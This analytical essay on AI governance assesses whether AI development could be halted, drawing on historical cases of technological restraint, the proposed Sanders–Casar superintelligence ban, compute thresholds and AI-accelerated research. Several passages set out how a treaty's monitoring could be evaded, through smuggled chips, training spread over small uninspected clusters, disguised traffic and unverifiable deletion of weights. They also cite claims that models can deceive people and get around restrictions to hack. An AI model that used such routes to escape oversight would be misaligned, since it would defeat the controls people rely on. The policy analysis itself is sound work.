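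CFCs are a better precedent for a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and nearly every country joined. Scientists could also detect violations. When emissions of one banned CFC rose in the 2010s, they traced much of the increase to eastern China by measuring the air. But manufacturers had other chemicals to sell, so the treaty required a fairly small sacrifice.

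None of the five refutes Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim, but the claim is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nobody can confirm that people have given something up for good, only that they haven't gone back to it yet. General technologies are also rare, and there is no clear case of a serious worldwide attempt to give one up. Even three failed attempts would be weak evidence, because a method that works half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

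### How researchers looked for more cases

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people underestimate how ordinary restraint is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that safety or ethical concerns have drastically slowed, including fracking, gene drives and much medical research. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

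A profitable technology can be delayed even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". Her examples support that, but most of them are delays, and penicillin was eventually developed.

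AI Impacts went on to study a few cases in more detail in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project covers situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then choose promising ones. This method can show that restraint is possible and what helped it, but not how often it works, because the researchers weren't looking for failures.

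The definition also leaves out harm that decision-makers expect to suffer themselves. An AI catastrophe could kill the executives who caused it, so if they believe in the danger, restraint should be easier than in these cases.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three studies Jeffrey Heninger completed, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. In a challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. Research ethics boards get the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly, but little blame if people die because they refused one. An AI regulator with the same incentives would probably be cautious too.

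Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Yet climate scientists and activists prevented even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody had shown the method to be safe, which is hard to show without experiments. The scientists' taboo was strong but easily broken. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

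AI Impacts doubts that a taboo of this kind would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers on it.

### Forgotten cases and overrated ones

Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember only the weapons that governments built. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. In England, investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

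People who remember an abandoned technology may assume it never would have worked. Maas warns that this assumption hides decisions that governments actually made because of risk, treaties or public pressure.

Some abandoned technologies had little to offer, and it is a mistake to count these as sacrifices. Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it is hard to think of a military purpose that smaller bombs couldn't serve. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and conventional aircraft were already available. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers preferring petrol cars as more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time probably mattered more. Grace raises a similar doubt about her own list, saying that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful.

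Maas also keeps a longer list of candidates, with subjective scores for how strong the restraint was and how well each case transfers to AGI. The scores are necessary because a raw count would give a hovertrain the same weight as a nuclear weapon. Judging by the scores, the forgotten cases also seem to matter less than their number implies, since a technology that few people remember was probably not making anyone $100 billion a year.

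### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is clearly valuable, since France gets about 70% of its electricity from it. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger estimates what the United States gave up. He assumes that under better regulation nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. Switching a fifth of the country's annual supply of about 4 billion megawatt-hours from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, and the cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths and, leaving aside the climate benefits, save hardly any money.

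The United States held back nuclear power without Congress ever banning reactors. Regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction, and reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. No reactor begun in the country between 1978 and 2013 was completed. Companies that build few reactors also learn little about building them cheaply, so the lack of construction helped keep costs high and discouraged further construction.

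Elsewhere, voters and politicians made the decision openly. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed its last plant by 1990. In 2011, after the accident at Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected a plan to return to nuclear power. Germany decided that year to close its plants, and the last one shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year and led to 1,100 deaths, while the reduction in waste and accident risk was worth $0.2 billion.

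A government can refuse a profitable technology for decades, even when it loses a lot by doing so. But the governments that refused nuclear power had coal and gas to use instead, and they didn't stop France or China from building reactors.

The strength of the temptation also depends on who would have received the benefits. If $16 billion a year were shared equally among Americans, each would get less than $50, and few people would lobby for that amount. AI Impacts considers uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation.

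Recent events support that doubt. Technology companies need a lot of reliable electricity for AI, and they can pay for it. AEI's *America's AI Future Rests on Nuclear Power* reports that Microsoft has agreed to buy power from a restarted plant at Three Mile Island, the site of a partial meltdown in 1979. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), such companies are also partnering with startups that design small reactors. Slashdot's *World Bank Lifts Ban on Funding Nuclear Energy in Boost To Industry* reports that the World Bank has dropped its decades-old ban on financing nuclear energy. Construction is slower to change. AEI counts more than 80 reactors being built around the world, but none in the United States.

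### Human cloning

Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Many laboratories could probably attempt the same with human cells, but there has been no confirmed birth of a cloned baby.

Human cloning and genetic modification are the best example of restraint without a binding worldwide treaty. Grace thinks they would make countries more competitive, yet hardly any country pursues them, and governments held back without an explicit agreement. This counts against the objection, which Sotala and Yampolskiy attribute to the sociologist James Hughes, that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries.

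However, there was little incentive to clone people. A government that cloned its best physicist would wait about 25 years to learn whether the clone was good at physics, a point the founders of Mechanize make in more general terms. Most people who want children have easier ways to have them. Dolly the sheep was also the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and few parents or doctors would accept such odds.

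A clinic might edit an embryo's genes in secret, but it would struggle to benefit from its success while hiding the child. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two babies, and a court sent him to prison. Punishing one person can deter the next when a single violation does limited damage, but it would be much less useful against somebody who had already built a superintelligence.

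### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and an international convention banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. At its height it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

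The convention had no inspectors. A laboratory that grows dangerous bacteria for a weapon can look much like one that grows them for a vaccine, so outsiders who suspected the Soviet Union of making biological weapons had little proof. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues requires inspections of data centres partly to avoid this problem, though breaches of its ban on research would be nearly as hard to confirm as the Soviet programme was.

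The Soviet violation didn't destroy the convention, and the United States didn't restart its own programme. The United States could tolerate falling behind in biological weapons because they are hard to aim and can infect the country that uses them, and because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. But a government that discovered a rival's secret AGI project after 17 years might already be too far behind to catch up.

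Hughes objects that the ban on biological weapons is a bad precedent for giving up AGI, because no country has given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research. He is right that states gave up only one use of a broad field. He adds that AGI research has no clear line between safe and dangerous work. But outsiders couldn't easily see such a line in biology either, and the ban has still kept most countries from building these weapons.

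### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. According to Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, immune systems and antibiotics might fail to stop them, and the viruses and other organisms that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them. The bacteria could then spread through people, crops and wildlife.

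Funders in the European Union, the United States and China paid for work on mirror life, in some cases as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 prominent scientists warned that mirror life was dangerous. Leading scientists in all three places now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that several of them had tried to.

This is impressive because those scientists gave up their own research goal before any accident had happened. But they gave up little else, since by most accounts mirror bacteria have no substantial benefits. The useful products are individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. Researchers can keep making these molecules. The United Nations University describes their risks as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high".

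Scientists still disagree about how early to stop work towards mirror organisms. Laboratories have already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisers warned that further progress of this kind could make a mirror organism cheaper and easier to build, so that a wider range of people might try. John H. Evans and four colleagues would prefer to avoid a ban. *How to Safely Study "Mirror Life"* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) summarises their alternative, in which researchers pause at set points to decide whether the next step is safe.

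It is also unclear how complete the restraint is. Ireland writes that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. The WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists "have begun early work towards creating mirror bacteria". Both may be true if the early work has stopped or concerns parts that have other uses.

Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues estimate in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) that mirror life may be 10 to 30 years away. Two years of restraint is therefore a weak test, because nobody could have built a mirror cell in that time. Restraint will be harder once a small team can build one. RAND researchers are already trying to prepare for that in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026).

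### AI by the same criteria

The last row of the table concerns a halt to AI more capable than today's.

| Technology | What restraint gives up | Who could build it | Substitutes | Visibility of a violation | Duration so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year per country | Dozens of countries | Coal, gas, renewables | Very high | Decades in some countries, none in others |
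| Geoengineering | Perhaps $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Large countries | Cutting emissions, at greater cost | High if used on a large scale | Since 1974, weaker since 2006 |
| Human cloning | Small and slow to arrive | Many laboratories | Other ways to have children | Low at first, high after a birth | About 30 years |
| Biological weapons | Some military advantage | Dozens of countries | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Low | About 50 years, with a major violation |
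| Mirror bacteria | Very little | Nobody yet | Mirror molecules made without cells | Low | Two years |
| More capable AI | Probably trillions of dollars in total | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Existing models and narrow systems, in part | High for large training runs, low for research | No general halt |

In most of these cases, people gave up one use of a technology and kept the wider field. States gave up germ warfare but kept biology, and doctors in countries without nuclear power still use radioactive materials. These cases therefore don't contradict Sotala and Yampolskiy's claim as it applies to giving up AI altogether. The claim is less relevant to a superintelligence ban that lets people keep their present models, although such a ban would still cover a much wider range of uses than any case in the table.

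AI least resembles these technologies when it comes to money. Its revenue goes to a few large companies that can hire lobbyists, whereas the savings from nuclear power would have been spread over the public at less than $50 a person. Maas observes that unilateral restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing to sell along the way. Strong control by a single institution and public aversion to the technology also helped. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. He is even more clearly right today that AI developers have something to sell along the way.

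The small number of capable actors makes AI easier to hold back. Far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than can grow dangerous bacteria, and they need scarce chips. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cautions that the same hardware has many harmless uses, so AI may need closer monitoring than other technologies did. The advantage of having few capable actors may also be temporary. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if somebody creates a catastrophically dangerous model, governments will have to monitor even small clusters that could run it.

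AI may also leave less room for error. Two nuclear plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a policy that prevents most plants prevents most of the waste. AI Impacts notes that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still fail, because one country that kept building, as France did with nuclear plants, would be enough to create the danger. Of the technologies in the table, only mirror bacteria clearly pose the same problem.

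Grace would say that the economic comparison assumes too much. She argues that an AI that would probably destroy its makers is worth no more to them than a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which nobody needs a treaty to prevent. On this view, superintelligence is comparable to mirror bacteria, however much money today's models make. But biologists could agree about mirror bacteria because hardly anyone expected to gain from them. Many AI developers expect to control what they build, and as long as they do, they will also expect to make a fortune from it.

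## Whether a stopping line can be drawn and held

People who want to stop AI development have to decide where the limit lies, put it into a law or treaty, and keep it effective as the technology changes. The first step was easier for the biologists who agreed not to create mirror bacteria, because they could describe what they were giving up.

### Drawing a line on a slope

Goertzel and Pitt doubted that governments would regulate AGI, partly because no clear boundary separates it from narrow AI. In *Wisdom at the Brink*, a draft book on dangerous technologies, Bess (2018) wrote that without effective regulation, machines would probably improve through "a gradual, messy series of innovations" that blurred that boundary further.

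The law can set a limit on something that changes gradually. Speed limits and voting ages work well enough, even though nothing special happens to a car at 50 km/h or to a person on their eighteenth birthday. They work because a police officer can measure speed and a clerk can check a birth date, and because a slightly wrong limit does little harm. AI capabilities are harder to measure, and a slightly wrong limit could do more harm. Gradual progress also makes a limit harder to hold, since each new model is only somewhat better than the last and its developer can always argue that the dangerous step comes later.

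Training compute is the easiest thing to measure. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But nobody knows how much is dangerous. Proposed limits range from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty to Aguirre's 10²⁷, which is a thousand times higher, and two bills before Congress use 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Training compute is also only a proxy for ability, because a model can get better answers by working longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training compute.

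A limit on measured capability would more directly target the abilities people fear, but a regulator can test a model only after someone has trained it. The score also depends on the software used to run the model. Better software raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from under 63% to almost 100%, so the same model would have met a legal limit of 80% with the original software and exceeded it with the better software. Legislators would have to specify the software as well as the score, and developers would keep inventing better software.

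A law can also forbid a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, without defining general intelligence. But most abilities come in degrees, and a list that doesn't specify the degree may cover far more than its drafters meant.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that uses all three kinds of line. It would ban superintelligence, which it defines by capability; pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines by compute; and ban systems that have any of six listed traits.

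The definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is close to the usual definition of AGI. The bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The new wording moves the line from AGI to somewhere above it.

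If the stopping line is defined by comparing AI with humans across many domains, a court would still have to decide which humans and which tasks to use. Some models on sale may already qualify if the comparison is with an average adult on tasks done at a keyboard, but none does if it is with the best expert in each field. The court would also have to decide how to count domains, since a model can be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in management, and the answer could depend on whether algebra and geometry count as one domain or two.

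Another definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Regulators could not test for that ability directly, so they would have to infer it from tests of narrower skills, such as hacking computers or deceiving people.

The sponsors' stated aim was to prevent "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). But both definitions concern what a system can do, so the ban would also cover a superintelligence that people had learned to control. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the ban being permanent (Marcus 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He is open to a pause lasting several years, but only until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

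The pause is easier to apply. Stan reports that it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing an advanced system.

The bill's list of six traits has drawn the sharpest legal criticism. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the bill defines a "precursor" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six traits, including inside a company. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’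 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the ability to deceive humans or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list, so by the sponsors' own account companies already sell what it would forbid. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he hoped AI would bring medical breakthroughs. The bill may spare a program like AlphaFold, but it is hard to see how it could spare a general language model, since any such model can write a convincing lie.

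This matters more because the penalties are severe. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports prison terms of up to 20 years, and Schlangen notes that they apply to reckless as well as intentional violations. A cautious company would have to withdraw products its lawyers were unsure about, while a bolder one might keep selling them and fight the case.

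Congress could fix some of this by setting a threshold, such as forbidding only AI that more than doubles the speed of AI research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a range for the speed-up that includes values well below and well above double, so even METR, which has studied the question most closely, couldn't say whether Anthropic had crossed that line. The report adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. A government agency could demand to see that evidence, but METR saw it and was still very uncertain.

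A trait concerning weapons is better because researchers can test for it. They can give some volunteers a model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of the task. The result will be rough, but a legislator can specify how large a difference is too much. If the sponsors kept that trait and dropped "deceive humans", the list would be much easier to defend, but it would no longer stop the development of general AI.

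### What governments could lose

Even a well-drafted line is useless if governments can no longer enforce it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) assumes an arrangement like his colleagues' draft treaty, describes 15 developments that would weaken it, and judges whether governments could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
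|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Tricks that defeat chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | |
| Training thresholds | | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or more computing per answer |
| Dangerous models | | | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive by itself |
| Politics | Company lobbying; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

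Governments can reverse decisions, including their own, and can find hardware with great effort, but no one can erase everyone's knowledge of a method or prove that every copy of a file has been deleted.

Most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. Barnett worries about smuggled chips, which leave no sales records, and about governments that see a ban coming and stockpile chips beforehand. Military sites are a particular problem because even a government that has hidden nothing in them may refuse to let a rival look inside, and the rival then can't tell whether chips are hidden there. If inspectors couldn't trust their monitoring equipment, governments could cut the power to the chips and let each other check that it was off. This would work, but it would also stop people from using existing models on those chips, and being able to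 keep using them is one of the main attractions of the treaty.

Spreading a training run over many sites could defeat a limit on cluster size. The draft treaty leaves 16-chip clusters uninspected. One such cluster would need more than two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but a hundred working together with no loss of efficiency would take about a week. The hundred clusters would cost around $50 million, and each would be legal by itself. In practice, the links between them would slow training, though companies are publishing research on how to reduce the slowdown. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of uninspected clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic such a run would produce, but a competent group might disguise the traffic.

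Political support could fade as well. As firms, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, they will see more to lose by stopping. AI companies will have more money for lobbying, and Barnett expects some to use their own systems to influence opinion. But he thinks job losses and misuse could also turn people against AI, and that dependence matters less if everyone can keep the models they have.

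Barnett considers most of the political problems reversible, which is somewhat reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites while deeply distrusting each other. But a reversible problem can cause a permanent one. If states refuse inspections for five years and then change their minds, researchers will have had five more years to publish better methods. In Barnett's own analysis, refused inspections cause limits on research to fail, which lets algorithms improve.

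Barnett thinks governments may lose control without warning, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or how to tell when a model is capable enough to start a dangerous chain of research. He therefore wants governments to act early. The measures he proposes for now are modest, though his argument could justify almost any precaution and his institute does want a halt. Governments would track chips, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, keep the number of chip factories small, and require companies to report what their models can do. Even a government with no intention of stopping AI development might want most of these measures.

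### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. At full power, 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts excluding cooling, as much as a town uses. Eight H100s draw less than 6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. Inspectors can use satellites to look for a building that houses 100,000 chips, but they can't search every office for eight.

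The weights are also easy to copy. Those of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training produces many copies, because developers run the model on many machines and save it regularly in case something fails. A company that deleted a dangerous model as promised might have no way to prove it. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. The Sanders–Casar bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but officials who watched a company wipe its machines couldn't rule out a copy made earlier.

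For this reason Barnett wants the line drawn well below the point of danger. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to build a harmful one, or that somebody could modify to do so. That is about as broad as the bill's "could lead to", but he would use the definition only to decide how strict a compute limit should be. Developers would have to stay under a numerical limit, and wouldn't risk prison over the meaning of "lead to", as they would under the bill.

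Limits on use could still be partly effective. A few chips can run only a small number of copies of a large model. Running a hundred thousand copies as researchers, day and night, would require a large data centre, as well as chips for their experiments. Inspectors who watched the large centres could therefore prevent the most ambitious uses of a leaked model, but not those that need only one copy, such as asking how to make a weapon.

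### How fast a threshold erodes

Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The time the requirement takes to fall from one level to another is

years = log(starting compute ÷ later compute) ÷ log(yearly factor)

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today, and the law forbids runs above 10²⁴. The compute needed has to fall a hundredfold before anyone can legally train such a model. If it falls threefold each year, that takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years. The table gives the time needed to reach other levels. The last level is the size of run that 16 H100s can finish in a week.

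| Compute needed for the same ability | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10²² FLOP | 8.4 years | 4 years | 2.2 years |

If algorithms became 60× more efficient each year, a compute limit would be out of date before most governments had finished setting up an inspectorate. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but even at 3× they would have to cut it by two thirds every year. More ordinary developers would then need permission, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. If a single gaming card were ever enough for general machine intelligence, compute limits would stop working altogether, and a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects might make that possible at once.

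The yearly factor measures what researchers achieved while companies paid them very well and gave them more chips each year. A halt would take away much of the money and the large experiments, so progress would probably slow even if research stayed legal. If limits on research held improvement to 20% a year, the hundredfold fall would take 25 years. Each tenfold cut in the threshold adds only about two years if the yearly factor is 3, and seven months if it is 60, so no plausible choice of threshold makes as much difference as slowing research that much.

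### When AI does the research

All of this assumes that people do the AI research. If the models a government permits can also improve AI, capability may rise past the intermediate level the government intended. Companies give conflicting accounts of how much models already contribute to improving AI.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its own progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed one new model's unusually good score to more compute and organizational investment.

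The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. Much of the conflict may come from that phrase, which the article uses for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. People could still be making every important decision. Such help could also be a major factor without speeding up overall progress, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and AI only makes up the difference. The article also mentions faster releases, but these can mean smaller steps between models. The October report deserves more weight because it contains figures, and because an executive in an interview has reason to make progress sound exciting.

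Amodei describes a more dramatic change, a considerable acceleration in the summer of 2026. METR, an outside group with unusual access, estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, which supports his account for Anthropic. Anthropic may be ahead of Google in this respect, or the two companies may be measuring different things.

There is also evidence that AI can't yet do all of AI research by itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a new machine-learning method on their own. They asked the models to find something as good as a recent technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the paper the technique came from. The best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This was only one technique, and models may be better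 at other kinds of research, but the result suggests that they speed up coding and experiments more than they supply ideas.

Even a doubling of research speed would cut the 4.2 years in the example to 2.1. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 would give between 1.4 and 3.2 years. This conversion is rough because METR measured the overall growth of capabilities, which also depends on how many chips a company has. If the speed-up kept growing, the time would be shorter still. Research that started at twice the normal speed and doubled in speed each year would make those 4.2 years of progress in about 16 months.

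AI also makes limits on research harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, but interviews won't reveal a model working on better algorithms in a private data centre. A treaty that let people keep using today's models would therefore need to monitor what large users do with them, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody is training a new one. Under Barnett's definition, models that can substantially speed up AI research already require this kind of monitoring, so the least demanding version of his plan may no longer be available.

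Casar proposes a "skinny bill" that would forbid recursive self-improvement and little else. Asked how it would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which Schlangen notes uses the term once and doesn't define it. Google's figures illustrate the difficulty. If 88% of code changes needed a person, 12% didn't, and some of those probably affected how the company builds models. Congress could set a clear rule that a person must approve every such change, but an engineer who approves hundreds a day isn't checking them closely. Amodei's compulsory wait before a company uses a new model in its research is easier to enforce because an inspector can check a date, although someone still has to decide which models count as new.

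### Models that anyone can download

The strongest open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the weights, are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led them on one independent index in early December. If Parekh is right that China is about nine months behind the United States, anyone will be able to download a model with a new ability perhaps nine months, or somewhat more, after the ability first appears in an American company's model.

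If an American agency finds that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it can order the company to block such requests or withdraw the model. This protects people for some months. After that, the order does little unless China has stopped its own developers from publishing an equivalent model.

The same lag limits any line that applies in only one country. A worldwide limit on training would hold back open-weight developers too, but the models they had already published would stay in circulation. Users could train them further on small clusters and write better software around them. Governments therefore can't now stop below the level of the best published model plus whatever people can add to it, and that level rises with every release. The sponsors of the American bill want their new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which could work for a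 model on a company's own servers but not for one on thousands of private drives.

### Which lines could last

Of the possible stopping lines, a worldwide limit on large training runs is the one governments could best hold, if the United States and China both wanted it. They would need to monitor a few chip factories and some large data centers. How long the limit would work depends on how far it is below the amount of compute at which training becomes dangerous, because better methods reduce the compute needed. If the danger begins at 10²⁷ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴, the margin lasts about six years if training efficiency improves 3× a year, and less than two if it improves 60× a year. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ would leave no margin, so better methods would start to defeat it immediately.

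Requiring a capability test before release could also work for many years, if companies keep their weights secret and somebody keeps writing harder tests. The test would delay public access to stronger models, but companies could still build them and use them internally, which is where recursive self-improvement would happen. If only one country required the test, it would delay public access to a given ability for about as long as another country took to catch up.

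A ban on AI that improves AI is the most important line for keeping AI at an intermediate level, and the hardest to define. Governments could probably enforce a crude version in large data centres, for example by forbidding AI systems from working autonomously on new training methods. In small data centres, they would have to rely on whistleblowers and chance discoveries. As long as models need people to supply the main ideas, as today's do, the small centres may not matter much. If a published model could supply those ideas itself, the ban would fail soon afterwards.

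Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, which is possible on these figures only if research slows drastically. If progress slowed to 20% a year, a thousandfold margin would last about 38 years. The inspectors they propose would be good at counting chips, but a halt of that length depends mainly on the ban on research, where a violation may involve only an idea and a few experiments on a small cluster.

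## How rising capabilities changed the willingness to stop, 2023 to 2026

Inspectors could probably enforce a worldwide limit on large training runs for some years, but only if governments and companies wanted one. Between 2023 and 2026, AI models went from writing passable essays to proving famous theorems and breaking into computer systems. This gave people new reasons both to stop and to carry on, with implications for how firms and governments would behave.

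| Effect of more capable AI | Why it might matter | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Useful products | People who already have very good AI have less need of better AI | Firms and customers put up with delays |
| Visible warnings | Capable models cause accidents that weak ones can't | Restraint follows incidents, and worse incidents bring more of it |
| Models to study | Researchers can find faults and test remedies | Developers hold back models that fail tests |
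| Better verification | AI tools can help people monitor what a developer's models do | Companies accept more checks on their work |
| Revenue | Each new model earns more | Companies keep delays short |
| Dependence | Firms and public services come to rely on AI | Users resist limits |
| Lobbying | AI companies can afford more influence | Governments leave the rules to the companies |
| Military value | Better AI is a better weapon | Governments control who gets a model but don't limit its development |

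Public statements are weak evidence of willingness to stop, because a chief executive gives up little by praising caution. Better evidence comes from what each company withheld, for how long, what it lost as a result, and whether a rival supplied the same thing in the meantime.

### The 2023 letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it.

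No leading laboratory paused in response. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. But he was describing OpenAI's own plans, and any company between two large training runs can look as if it is holding back.

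One explanation for why the laboratories didn't stop is that people had little reason to be frightened, since the models of 2023 had done little worse than make things up and insult people. Another is that each laboratory needed to trust the others to stop too, and the letter gave it no way to check whether they had. One episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Later in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Such a promise is easier to make while the level of capability that would trigger it is still far away.

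### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Only selected organisations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to secure their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A manager at the company said it was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

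The restriction on public access therefore lasted about two months. Anthropic lost some sales, but its and OpenAI's combined revenue still more than tripled that year by August. The restriction also used up little of Anthropic's lead. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them.

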